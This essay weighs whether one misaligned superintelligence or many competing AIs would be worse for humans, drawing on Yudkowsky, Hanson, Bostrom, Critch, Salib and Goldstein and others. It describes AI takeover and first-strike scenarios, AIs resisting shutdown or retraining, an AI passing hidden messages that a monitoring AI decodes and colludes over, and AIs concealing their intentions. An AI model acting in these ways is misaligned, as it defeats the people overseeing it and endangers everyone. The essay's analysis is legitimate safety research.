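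If Hanson is right, misaligned AI is less of a loss than it seems, because the future it replaces would also have moved away from present values. But his argument doesn't make it any less bad for AIs to kill the people alive at the time. Competition among many AIs would continue the drift in values that Hanson describes, while a single AI with fixed values would end it. Someone who fears drift above all therefore has a reason to prefer one AI, provided that it is aligned.

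### What more AIs would add

According to the third premise, each additional AI built without a solution to alignment comes from the same process that fails to give AIs human values. Having many AIs does not remove the need for a solution. Yudkowsky points out that getting even one friendly AI in a large population requires someone to solve the technical problem before the takeoff, and that higher returns on self-improvement leave less time to solve it. He concedes that one friendly AI among a million would secure humans a small share of the future.

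Competition favors values that help their holders succeed. Kindness helped humans partly because they needed one another, but an AI that gains nothing from humans would not be under the same pressure to be kind to them. Some people still expect competition to improve AIs' values. In the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*, one reader proposed a world of competing AIs that would never merge into one, since evolution and competition between groups had been good at developing values. Another objected that replacing one AI that has bad goals with a group that never settles on any only adds randomness. The first reader answered that it is unwise to replace evolution without knowing what it has been selecting for.

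Modern language models are a reason to reconsider the first and third premises. When Yudkowsky wrote these texts, he mostly had in mind AIs whose designers would have to specify their goals. Developers now train a model to predict enormous amounts of human writing, then train it further on people's judgments of its behavior. Such a model can describe in great detail what people care about, so nobody has to write human values down from scratch.

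This is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, because an AI can know what people want without wanting it for them, just as a swindler may understand a victim's hopes very well. But it no longer seems right to treat each new AI's goals as a random draw from all possible goals. A better third premise would be that each additional AI adds a set of values that resembles human values to an unknown degree. How bad that is depends on how fragile human values are and on what happens to an AI's values once it can revise them.

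Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects the first such minds to be tangles of makeshift parts, whose eventual goals depend on how they happen to resolve their internal conflicts. Carlsmith observes that this describes human minds too, and asks why the result should be so much worse for AIs that people have trained to be nice in familiar situations. A defender of Yudkowsky can answer that, in familiar situations, an AI whose values nearly match human ones behaves the same as an AI whose values match exactly. Good behavior in today's models is therefore evidence that their values are close to human ones, but weaker evidence that their values would stay close if they became much more powerful. The same limit applies to experiments on whether AIs share values or collude.

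If the premise fails because some AIs turn out aligned and others do not, the number of AIs matters a great deal, since each additional AI is another chance at an aligned one. The number matters much less if they all turn out aligned or all turn out misaligned.

### Why humans might have no part in the gains

Humans could not install the improvements that AIs could share with one another. Yudkowsky notes that human neurons fire about 200 times a second and that the brain has no port for loading new algorithms. Scanning a brain into a computer would not help much, because the copy would still be huge, tangled, undocumented, and not designed for upgrading. In 2008 he had called the barriers to sharing improvements large between differently designed AIs, far larger for scanned humans, and practically absolute for biological humans.

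Even if an improvement could cross over, he thinks AIs would have better uses for their effort. He compares this to opening a shop in North Korea. A determined trader might sneak past the border guards and do some business, but anyone looking for the best return would invest elsewhere. Only someone who cared about North Koreans would bother. Similarly, an AI would gain more by improving another AI.

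David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage is a standard reason to expect trade anyway. It holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialize in what it gives up least to produce. Yudkowsky replies that by this reasoning unemployment should not exist. It exists because employers must train workers, supervise them and check their work, and cannot fully trust strangers. Suppose a task takes an AI ten seconds, but explaining it to a human and checking the result takes fifteen. Hiring the human would waste five seconds of the AI's time even if the human worked for free. For an AI running at a million times human speed, which Yudkowsky considered physically possible, half a minute of conversation would be equivalent to about a year.

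An AI could use a slower program that needs less computing power to talk to people, so the effort of talking to them may not be decisive. However, their work would still need checking, and comparative advantage does not guarantee a wage that a person can live on.

The comparison with a closed country also has a weakness, because it treats humans only as a place to invest when they could also be investors. Humans own the land, the computers and the companies when the takeoff begins. Someone in a closed country who owned shares abroad could grow rich even if nobody built a factory in that country. In the same way, humans could share in the gains without improving their brains or finding work, as long as the AIs respected their property.

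Whether several AIs would leave out human values depends on the agreements they make. Yudkowsky suggests that AIs could come to trust one another by reading each other's source code. If they do, humans may have no place in those agreements, because humans cannot offer the same assurance.

Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, later asked Yudkowsky on Twitter about a balance of power among AIs that keeps the law in force. Yudkowsky replied that superintelligences able to coordinate in this way would form a natural coalition that excludes mammals, so humans would have no part in the balance. D'Angelo countered that prosecutors and defense lawyers also deal with each other more than with the citizens they represent, yet the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky answered that lawyers cannot casually exterminate everyone else. His argument therefore requires the AIs to be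 far more powerful than humans, as well as to form a coalition.

The idea about source code also fits today's AIs poorly. A language model consists mostly of billions of learned numbers, and someone with a copy of them still can't tell what the model would do in every situation. Two such AIs might at first have little more reason to trust each other than two governments do. But they could test copies of each other in ways that nobody can test a human, or build a new AI together that both trust. Humans would have to rely on the methods they already use with rivals whose minds they cannot read, such as deposits, inspections and treaties.

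### From exclusion to losing everything

People left out of economic growth may just stay poor, as many North Koreans have. The argument that a balance of power would not protect humans must therefore also show that AIs would take what humans already have. Yudkowsky argues that matter and energy are useful for nearly any goal, so an AI would have reason to take humans' resources even if it did not hate them. In the 2008 debate he added that the AIs would all benefit from cutting slow, defenseless and unproductive humans out of the system, and could easily agree to do it.

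Hanson told Yudkowsky that most economists would disagree. He argued that the AIs would need institutions to cooperate on a large scale and keep the peace among themselves, and that it would be hard to destroy humans without damaging those institutions. He therefore expected future AIs to enforce at least limited property rights, such as rights to land or sunlight. Even unproductive people from an earlier age would then keep a tiny fraction of an enormous income, which would be plenty to live on. He did not expect the AIs to honor claims that gave such people most of the world's income. Yudkowsky asked him how exactly a poor majority of AIs would reject those larger claims. This question is hard for Hanson because a majority that can cancel large claims might be able to cancel small ones too.

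If humans hold only a small share of the world's resources, that share may be safer because it isn't worth the risk of a war among the AIs. Suppose humans hold a thousandth of the world's resources, and a war would destroy a tenth of them. Seizing the human share would be worth it only if the chance of starting a war were below 1 percent. If the AIs keep the peace through a general rule against seizing property, breaking it once could easily carry a greater risk than that. But if they rely on commitments they can verify directly, they could agree to make an exception for humans and trust one another as much as before. Colonial governments in North America made a similar exception when they enforced property rights among settlers while taking land from Indigenous people.

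The protection Hanson describes therefore weakens as AIs get better at verifying each other's promises. As long as they are bad at it, several AIs would need institutions to keep the peace, unlike a single AI. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't account for this difference. Even then, on Hanson's account, humans would get only survival and a comfortable income, and the rest of the future would still go to whatever the AIs value.

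## The view that several AIs give humans a better chance

Survival and a comfortable income would be far better than what Yudkowsky expects from a single misaligned AI, so the number of AIs would matter a great deal if having several secured even that much for humans. Writers who prefer several AIs offer four reasons for hope. Rival AIs could stop one another from taking over. AIs that trade with one another would need laws, and those laws might protect humans too. Humans could be useful allies in conflicts between AIs. If several groups of people control powerful AIs, no group can easily use its AI to rule the rest.

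### Rivals that hold one another in check

The idea that AIs could restrain one another borrows from constitutional government. According to the Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a book chapter on living with non-human intelligences, the framers of the United States Constitution gave each official as little power as the job allowed and set institutions against one another, rather than trying to design an institution that would always have the right aims. They accepted a slower government in return for a lower risk of tyranny. The chapter recommends the same for AI. In a world of many AIs with different goals, each would depend on the others' work and so have a reason to defend the arrangement. The engineer Eric Drexler suggested in 1988 that "AI systems can control AI systems". Sam Altman of OpenAI later said he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad one, much as most people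 together restrain a few criminals.

Suppose one of five AIs secretly starts to gather computers for a takeover. Another notices the purchases and warns the rest, and together they cut off its electricity and network access. For this to work, the other four must be strong enough to stop it, able to see what it is doing, and willing to act. Humans don't need to be strong themselves, but they have to set up inspections and keep the AIs on separate computers while they still can.

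AIs may find it harder than politicians do to see what a rival is doing. A politician who wants more power has to recruit people, some of whom talk, but an AI can copy itself. AIs can also pass messages that people don't notice. The chapter describes an experiment in which De Witt and colleagues gave an AI bad inside news about Microsoft, told it not to reveal the news, and allowed it to talk about the weather. When asked about investing in Microsoft, the AI mentioned clouds on the horizon. People could not tell what it meant, but a second AI worked out the warning. An AI that is supposed to watch another could therefore be helping it instead.

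A reader of Sotala's *AI risk model* made the more basic objection that people favor checks and balances because power corrupts human rulers, but an AI with absolute power need not become a tyrant. Another replied that corruption isn't the only reason to avoid a single powerful ruler, since the makers of such an AI would have to get a very difficult problem exactly right the first time.

The reply seems right as long as nobody can verify an AI's values. Voters need checks on a president partly because they can't tell in advance who will abuse the office, and it matters little whether the president was always dishonest or became so later. If people could verify that an AI was aligned and would stay aligned, the case for checks would mostly disappear, and rival AIs would only get in its way.

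The first reader also pointed out that the extra AIs might have worse values than the original one. This is quite likely if the leading project is also the most careful. How much harm a worse AI could do depends on whether it can act alone. It can't take over most of the world's computers if the other AIs resist, so an extra AI adds little to that danger. But if any one AI could release a deadly virus before the others reacted, each extra AI would make a release more likely.

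Even if the checks work, they mainly protect the AIs from one another. Four misaligned AIs would have a reason to stop a fifth from seizing what humans own, because the seizure would make the fifth stronger. But the AIs could also keep the balance of power by dividing human property among themselves. Russia, Prussia and Austria did this to Poland between 1772 and 1795. Each worried about the others' gains, so they agreed on shares, and by the end no Polish state was left. To be safe from this, humans would need rules that the AIs have reasons to keep.

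### Laws that AIs need for themselves

Hanson thinks such rules matter more than the AIs' values. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares choosing future robots to choosing a country to live in. People who had to emigrate would look for a place with work for them, cheap goods and little crime, rather than check how its inhabitants answered a survey about values. While robots are about as capable as people, humans should want them to be able and law-abiding, because that makes them the best trading partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans are more like people choosing a country to retire to. Humans will then have little work to offer, so they will mostly need the robots to respect their property.

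Hanson adds an important condition, that the robots use the same law to keep the peace with humans as they use among themselves. A single AI would not need such a law because it would have no equals. One commenter on the post similarly argued that fair markets have only existed where someone stopped the most powerful people from cheating, so Hanson's future could not happen under a singleton but might if many AIs competed.

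Yudkowsky's answer was that AIs could keep the law among themselves and leave humans out of it. Two more recent proposals try to explain why they wouldn't. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, rely on trade. They argue that AIs should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies do. Without these rights, a misaligned AI is the property of a company that will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI has every reason to prevent this. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the situation with invented payoffs:

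| | AIs attack | AIs hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans hold back | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other holds back, attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000, and if the other attacks, attacking too brings 1,000 instead of nothing. So both attack and get 1,000, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. A peace treaty wouldn't solve this, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, no court would be left to enforce it. A legal right not to be switched off would also be unreliable. It benefits AIs only at humans' expense, so AIs would expect humans to withdraw it.

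But courts can enforce small contracts. An AI might, for example, supply a vaccine formula in return for computing time. Suppose each side gains 3 from every exchange. After 1,667 exchanges, each has gained just over 5,000, more than a successful surprise attack would have brought, and they can keep trading. Both sides would then rather keep the peace.

This depends on how much the AIs care about later exchanges. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But if each exchange is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, which is less than the payoff from attacking. With these payoffs, trade is better than attacking only if the discount is below 0.06 percent per exchange. They also say that the result requires trade to have no known end. An AI that knew when trade would stop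 would have a reason to attack before then, and humans who realized this would have a reason to attack even earlier.

Even when trade is worth more than war, fear can still lead to war, because a side that expects an attack does best to attack as well. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak. Humans would give up some of what they could have gained by controlling the AIs, which would be evidence that humans meant to cooperate.

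Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between groups of people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but they concern groups of people who differ far less in ability than humans and superintelligences would.

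Whether AIs would keep wanting human work depends on which resource they are short of. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to discover prime numbers and is better than people at everything. If it is short of computer chips, it gains by paying people to maintain its servers, because people can do that work without using the chips, which leaves them all for its mathematics. If it is short of energy, it would rather do the maintenance itself, since it uses less energy than people do. It would then also gain by taking the energy that keeps people alive.

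They accept that trade would not restrain an AI that could defeat humans with almost no losses. In one of their examples, a war destroys a fifth of all resources and each side is equally likely to win. Each side expects fighting to leave it with 40 percent of the original resources, on average, and would accept any peaceful division that gives it more. If the AIs' chance of winning rose to 90 percent, they would expect 72 percent from fighting, so humans could bargain for 28 percent at most. If the AIs were certain to win and the war destroyed nothing, humans could not bargain for anything.

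Salib and Goldstein treat all the AIs as one side, so much of their argument would apply to a single AI too. Having several AIs helps most when a court has to enforce a ruling against an AI that humans can't overpower. Other AIs could enforce it, and they might have reason to if they relied on the same court.

When the two discussed *AI Rights for Human Safety* on LessWrong, a reader asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. They answered that this depends on whether humans keep an advantage in producing something. Guive Assadi, who works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, has proposed a version of the argument that holds even if human work has no value, because humans could live entirely on income from land and companies. In *The case for AI property rights*, he asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth,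 which is worth about a trillion dollars, when they have enough votes to change the Constitution and would easily win a war. He answers that they hold back because every other state would fear being next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. Similarly, if a group of AIs robbed humans, each AI would fear being robbed next.

Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, questioned this in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). He said that Alaskans produce things and are much like other Americans, whereas humans in this future would produce nothing. AIs could agree to rob only those who do no useful work, so a working AI would have nothing to fear. Assadi replied that today's working AI will be obsolete one day. In his example, the weakest of three grades of AI still has jobs but can see that it will lose them to better AIs. By then it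 will own property and be in the same position as humans, so it would not want a rule that lets others rob those who do no useful work. Assadi also asked why humans couldn't get upgrades too, if upgrades could save AIs from becoming obsolete. Filan thought that AIs would probably be easier to upgrade. Assadi answered that a computer emulation of a human should be about as easy to work on as an AI.

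Assadi's reply works only if AIs expect to become obsolete, care about what happens to their property afterwards, and can't agree on a rule that singles out humans. His historical evidence is also weaker for this case than for the case of Alaska. He cites Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks seized nearly all land and factories and industrial output fell by 80 percent. But they took property from people who were running farms and businesses. Humans who live on rent would be more like the landlords of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan after the Second World War. Their governments made them give up much of their rented land at low prices, and all three economies went on to grow very fast. The landlords got some compensation and kept their lives and other legal rights, so this precedent suggests that humans could lose much of their property without losing everything.

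### Humans as a weak ally

Goldstein and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini have also tentatively concluded, on other grounds, that several superintelligences would be safer for humanity than one. One reason is that a large group would probably include some aligned AIs, even if each had only a one-in-ten chance of being aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also think humans could have influence even if most of the AIs were misaligned. Small states often influence world politics by joining coalitions, and humans might do the same.

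Even a weak ally can decide which side wins. Suppose two AIs each have 45 percent of the world's power, humans have 10 percent, and any side with more than half wins. Either AI can win with human help, so human support is very valuable. The same would be true if humans had only 2 percent and the AIs had 49 percent each. But if one AI has 55 percent, everyone else together can't stop it, so human support makes no difference.

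Humans would therefore need AIs that were closely matched and opposed to each other. Humans would also need something to offer, such as power stations and chip factories, and enough unity to offer it as a group. The ability to destroy these assets might also help. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that could cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, which would harm AIs much more than people. The hardest requirement is that the AI on the winning side keeps its promises after the victory, when it no longer needs human help. Other AIs might force it to, or it might want a reputation for loyalty because it expects to need allies again.

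Sotala doubts that humans could play AIs off against each other. He thinks superintelligent AIs would more likely manipulate humans, who might also be harmed in conflicts between the AIs. Humans could have AI advisers bargain for them, but they would need at least one they could trust. The coalition argument is therefore much stronger if one of the AIs is aligned.

Small states can be caught in the crossfire too. In 1914 Germany invaded Belgium despite a treaty guaranteeing its neutrality, and Britain went to war partly for that reason. Belgium got its independence back, but only after four years of occupation, with trenches running across part of the country. A war fought with weapons designed by superintelligences might leave no human survivors for an ally to save.

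Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of a long conflict between AIs. They say that having several AIs is safer the less likely such a conflict is, and that if it is likely enough, humans might do better to take a single gamble on one AI. Whether several AIs are safer than one also depends on the kind of conflict. AIs that compete through prices and lawsuits could leave humans unharmed for a long time, while even a short war could kill everyone.

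### No single group of people in control

An AI that does exactly what its owners want can also be dangerous, because the owners may use it to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), written for the research organization Forethought, examines this risk. People who want to take over a government now need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. AIs could do much of their work without refusing. Leaders might replace human staff with AIs that are loyal only to them. Developers might build secret loyalties into AIs that armies or ministries then use. Or a few people might have sole access to AIs that are far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking.

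Having several independent AI projects helps most against the risk that one group has sole access to advanced AI, since other groups would have AIs good enough to defend themselves with. It may also help detect secret loyalties, because one company's AI can test another's. It does much less to stop leaders from replacing their staff with obedient AIs, since a president could fill an army with such AIs from five different suppliers.

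The post *Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives further reasons to worry about a single project. If one organization held ultimate power, people inside it would compete fiercely to control it, and the most ruthless would often win, so a project that starts with good leaders might not keep them. Other countries might also attack before the project succeeded. The Foresight Institute chapter notes that a government's fear of a takeover could cause a nuclear war even if the takeover was impossible.

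Unlike the hopes about law and coalitions, this one assumes that the AIs obey people. It also assumes that the groups in control are independent and will not conspire. Even then, having more groups is safer only if a plot needs many of them. Suppose each of five groups has a 20 percent chance of joining a plot, independently of the others. A plot that needs all five has about a 0.03 percent chance of getting them, while a plot that needs only one has a 67 percent chance. Taking over a country whose other institutions have good AIs probably needs several groups, but spreading a disease to blackmail the world might need only one. The post lists the spread of dangerous biotechnology and hacking tools among the risks of having many AIs.

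A government could also take control of every AI company in its territory, and five companies would then act as one. Some people would welcome this in the right country, and the post mentions the view that the United States should use its lead to secure Enlightenment values worldwide before China catches up. Anyone who holds this view has to trust the American government in power at the time and every later one, since no outside rival would remain to restrain them.

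### What a fast takeoff would leave of these protections

All of these protections need more than one powerful AI, and Sotala thinks that a takeoff of only a few months makes a single AI more likely. But several AIs could still advance quickly at the same time. In that case, protections that AIs can carry out on their own would work better than those that require people to act.

AIs can monitor one another at their own speed, so checks might still work if the AIs remain about equally capable. But an AI only a week behind may not understand what it sees the leader doing. Human inspectors could do little unless they had already set up machines to shut off power or networks automatically.

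Salib and Goldstein argue that the laws granting these rights would have to be in place before AIs become dangerous, because legal change is slow and judges are unlikely to enforce an AI's contracts against written law, even if doing so would be wise. But even laws passed in time may not work in a fast takeoff, because the AIs could foresee that human work will be worthless to them within months and that trade will then end. Salib and Goldstein also explain that a side has a reason to attack at once if it is stronger now but expects to be weaker later, as humans would in a fast takeoff.

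Giving AIs rights could also bring the danger sooner by letting an AI buy the computers it needs to become unstoppable. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight and require them to report how they use computing power. If people could enforce those rules, the takeoff might not be fast.

A fast takeoff both strengthens and weakens Assadi's argument. If better AIs appeared every week, each AI would have more reason to fear becoming obsolete, and so more reason to want property to be safe. But an AI that expected to be overtaken next week might not trust property law to protect it, and might prefer to seize power while it was still ahead.

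Humans would be slow partners in a coalition. AIs could form and break alliances while a parliament was still arranging a debate, so people would have to commit in advance or let AIs negotiate for them. But power stations and factories take time to build even if the designs are ready, so for months after human advice had become useless, humans might still own things the AIs needed.

A fast takeoff makes coups easier, because a small group might need sole access to the best AI for only a few weeks. Davidson and his coauthors want developers to share powerful capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group ever has them alone. Developers would have to agree to this before the takeoff, and outsiders would need a way to find out whether a company was keeping a better AI to itself.

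## The view that several AIs bring dangers of their own

Some writers think competition could, over time, make humans lose nearly everything, even if half of the best AIs are aligned and control of them is spread across enough independent groups that no small group can seize power. AIs that ignore people may outgrow the AIs that look after them. Companies and governments may gradually stop needing people. The AIs, or the people who command them, may also start wars that humanity does not survive.

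### Why AIs that care about people might fall behind

An AI that spends part of its income on people has less left to invest, so its share of wealth can shrink even if no other AI attacks or robs it. Suppose two groups of AIs start with equal wealth and earn a return of 10 percent per period. The first group reinvests everything and grows by 10 percent, while the second spends a tenth of its return on people and grows by 9 percent. The second group's share of their combined wealth falls from 50 to 29 percent after 100 periods, and drops below 10 percent after about 240.

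Higher returns or more generous spending would speed this up:

| Growth of the AIs that reinvest everything | Growth of the AIs that spend on people | Periods until the caring group's share is below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 241 |
| 20% | 18% | 131 |
| 100% | 90% | 43 |
| 10% | 5% | 48 |

Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) applies similar reasoning to the settlement of space, and his chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) describes the life that would result. Settlers spread from Earth for up to a million years, and each settled star system sends "seeds" to new ones. Settlers who stop to enjoy themselves fall behind. After enough generations, everyone at the front is expanding about as fast as possible, with few luxuries and little concern for what they leave behind. Hanson gave at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5 percent of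 our descendants. He said he was neither praising this future nor warning against it.

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) considered what such competition might eliminate. In one scenario, computer copies of human minds hire specialized programs to do their arithmetic, then to talk for them, and finally to make decisions about their lives. Those who keep doing these things themselves are less efficient and lose out. The result could be a rich and complex society with nobody conscious in it. In another scenario, the workers stay conscious, but endless dull work has replaced friendship, art and play. Bostrom did not predict either outcome, but he argued that past progress is a poor reason to trust evolution to keep producing things we value.

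Chapter 11 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Grace summarizes in *Superintelligence 17*, describes the economics of a world with many AIs. Wages fall to about the cost of a machine that does the same work, which may be too little for a person to live on. Bostrom compares workers with horses, whose number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million in the early 1950s. All income then goes to the owners of capital. People who own some become very rich, and the rest need charity or redistribution. Grace also quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects the rich to keep paying other people well for personal services, though this would help only as long as many of the rich are people.

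AIs can also copy themselves very quickly. If the number of AIs doubles every week and the economy doubles every month, average income falls to about one two-hundredth of its starting level in ten weeks. If every new AI may draw on a common pool of resources, the copying continues until most AIs can barely pay for the computers they run on and have nothing to spare for humans. One way to avoid this is to make AIs provide for their copies out of their own wealth. *Superintelligence 18* notes that Bostrom also raises the possibility that the AIs' welfare matters morally. If it does, a huge population of miserable AIs could be a worse result than human poverty.

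### How much caring for people would cost

The growth illustration assumes that the caring AIs give up the same fraction of their returns in every period. An AI with a long horizon could instead reinvest everything now and spend on people later, when further growth would gain it little. In the illustration, it would still have half the wealth when it began to spend.

On Hanson's frontier, settlers who have fallen far behind could use a tiny fraction of their resources to stay where they are, and competition would select against that only weakly. A settled star system could also defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would take. Whoever stayed behind could therefore decide what most of the settled region was like.

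People alive now need to eat before growth ends, but feeding them need not become more expensive as AIs get richer. If the caring group's spending on people stays at its level in the first period of the illustration, 1 percent of the group's starting wealth in every period, the group's share of the wealth never falls below 47 percent.

Growth could also reach an energy limit first. The Earth receives about 9,000 times as much energy from sunlight as people now use. If energy use rises in proportion to wealth, and the two groups together start from today's energy use, they reach that limit after about 100 periods. The caring group then still has 29 percent of the combined wealth. Competition could resume in space, but the AIs would have had time to agree on how to divide space between them.

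Differences in growth alone are therefore a weak reason to expect aligned AIs to disappear. But an aligned AI that waits to help people has to keep its values throughout the wait, and Bostrom doubts that anyone could guarantee this. Copying can be nearly perfect, but an AI may still change as it learns and improves itself. Its property also has to stay safe from less scrupulous AIs. During the wait, people would have trouble telling whether it was aligned, because an AI that plans to help them later acts much like one that never will.

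Even if the caring AIs survive, their share of the world's wealth could shrink until it is very small, which Bostrom distinguishes from dying out. After 240 periods in the original illustration, the caring group would be almost a billion times as rich as when it started. People who mainly want a good life for themselves might be content with that. Bostrom still calls this a disaster, because most of the universe's resources would go to AIs that do nothing worthwhile with them.

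### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Human influence could also shrink if economies, states and cultures no longer need people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that these systems serve human interests fairly well at present, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

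American workers have long received about 60 percent of the country's output, and consumers do about 70 percent of the spending. If one company replaces its staff with cheaper AIs, its competitors have to do the same. People then earn less and buy less, so companies have less reason to make what people want.

Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which helps explain why many expanded schooling and the right to vote. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies has much less reason to listen to its citizens.

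Ideas have also needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AIs could keep such an ideology going. Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023, as a mild early example. Conversations and news stories about Sydney became training data for later models, and a few lines of instructions could then make other companies' models behave similarly.

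When people lose influence in one area, they find it harder to resist losing it in the others. Voters might want to protect wages, but companies can spend their profits from AI on influencing laws and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably on investments or state support but decide very little. In the harsher one, AIs outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores the related possibility that human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, but treats it as a tail risk.

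The number of AIs matters because competition drives much of the shift of control away from people. A single AI that controlled the world could leave people in charge of any activity without losing ground to a rival. With several AIs, companies and countries that keep people in charge lose ground to those that do not.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described how far this might go in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, companies buy software that automates management. The most automated companies make deals fastest and begin to trade mainly with one another. Within a few years they have retired almost all their workers and can mine, build and generate power with no outside help. Consumers get wonderful goods at very low prices, so it is hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm. By the time people agree that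 the companies are working against them, they depend on the factories too much to shut them down. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humans die out.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves instead of falling behind. It ends the same way each time. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues if one participant drops out and that different participants can carry out each step. Aligning or switching off one company's AI might therefore change little. No single AI takes over in this story, but the Earth ends up much as it would under one with non-human-like values. Competition preserves things like clean air and friendship only if they help companies keep up.

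Ordinary misalignment causes part of the disaster in this story, since Critch describes the companies' true objectives as opaque results of training. An AI that really served its company's shareholders would have no reason to let them suffocate. But even an obedient AI might gradually stop doing what its owners want. For example, a board might review its AI's decisions every week while a rival company closes deals within hours. To keep up, the board tells the AI to stop waiting for approval. The AI obeys, and from then on it makes some decisions that the board would have rejected. All the boards might prefer that everyone keep the weekly reviews, but none wants to be the only one that does.

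*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. Politics could interrupt it, because people who lose their jobs can still vote, and a twenty-year process would give them several elections in which to act. But there may never be an obvious moment to do so. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk with many agents and no single defining event. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it. Their pessimism is most convincing about competition between countries, since voters in one country can't slow down another.

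### Striking first and being caught in between

War could end human influence much sooner. Seth Herd, who works on alignment, argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) that several AIs could bring disaster even if each one obeys its owners. Any owner could order an AI to hide, perhaps in underground factories, and improve itself until it could defeat everyone else. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, with a growing number of players, and thinks the first to attack would probably win.

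The greater the advantage of surprise, the more an AI stands to gain by attacking first. In a simple case, two AIs each control half of the world's resources, and a war would destroy a fifth of the total and leave the rest to the winner. If whoever attacks first has a 70 percent chance of winning, attacking first yields an average of 56 percent of the original resources, compared with 50 percent under peace. Each AI would therefore attack even if it were sure that the other never would.

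If the first attacker's chance is only 60 percent, attacking yields an expected 48 percent, and both AIs would prefer peace. But an AI that waits while the other attacks can expect just 32 percent, so each AI does better to attack if it thinks the other is more than one-in-nine likely to do so. This calculation includes only resources. An aligned AI would also consider human deaths, but it might still attack if it expected a ruthless rival to do more harm.

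Countries with nuclear weapons face a similar problem. Submarines help deter a surprise attack because they can survive it and retaliate. AIs could hide weapons and copies of themselves for the same reason. Herd points out that the nuclear peace has involved only nine countries.

Plans for retaliation can cause a war. Critch imagines two countries whose AIs watch each other's weapons and retaliate automatically, until a malfunction in one system sets off a war that kills everyone. Putting people in charge of the final decision doesn't help if they have orders to retaliate and the system gives them false information. Simple programs already interact in unexpected ways. In *AI risk model*, Sotala cites the Flash Crash, in which American share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour in May 2010.

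AIs don't need crops or breathable air, so a war that destroyed only a fifth of what they value could destroy everything humans need. Such a war might also be slow. Critch describes a world war in which each side keeps reluctantly building more robots to kill the other side's citizens until nobody is left.

Rivalry can also make AIs more dangerous before anyone releases them. If five laboratories are spaced a month apart and a thorough safety test takes two months, the leader can't run the test without letting a rival overtake it. Sotala notes that careful projects may never get to release their AIs, and that more projects mean more chances for one to lose control. If each of ten projects has an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one will is about 40 percent.

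### What agreements would have to do

Almost everyone would gain from an agreement that prevented these races and wars. Critch wants to make competition less intense and to give AIs strong preferences against pushing people aside. Herd hopes the first governments to control such AIs will ban everyone else from building them, use their own AIs to enforce the ban, and share the benefits. A handful of governments might keep the peace this way for a while, but Herd doubts it would last unless the AIs found better ways to cooperate than humans have.

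The agreement would have to come early, because settlers who broke it might get too far ahead to catch. In a 1998 mailing-list message about *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson estimated that the resources needed to catch settlers who move ahead of the frontier grow roughly exponentially with their lead. He later wrote that the crucial time for coordination begins when competitive settlement of other stars first becomes possible.

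Bostrom argued in 2004 that only a singleton, a single highest authority, could control evolution permanently. It could tax minds that had given up everything but work and subsidize those that had not. A country that did this alone would grow more slowly than its rivals and eventually lose its influence or drop the policy. A singleton might emerge from a war if AIs could commit permanently to an alliance. Beings that care about more than growth could then bargain for a safe place in the winning alliance. The singleton could be a treaty among many AIs rather than a single AI, but it would bring back the danger of one authority with the wrong values.

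### Dangers that come quickly and dangers that take years

A fast takeoff makes war and careless racing more likely. It gives AIs more reason to strike before a rival overtakes them, and governments less time to negotiate a treaty. Safety testing also becomes a greater competitive disadvantage when a delay of a few days can decide who leads.

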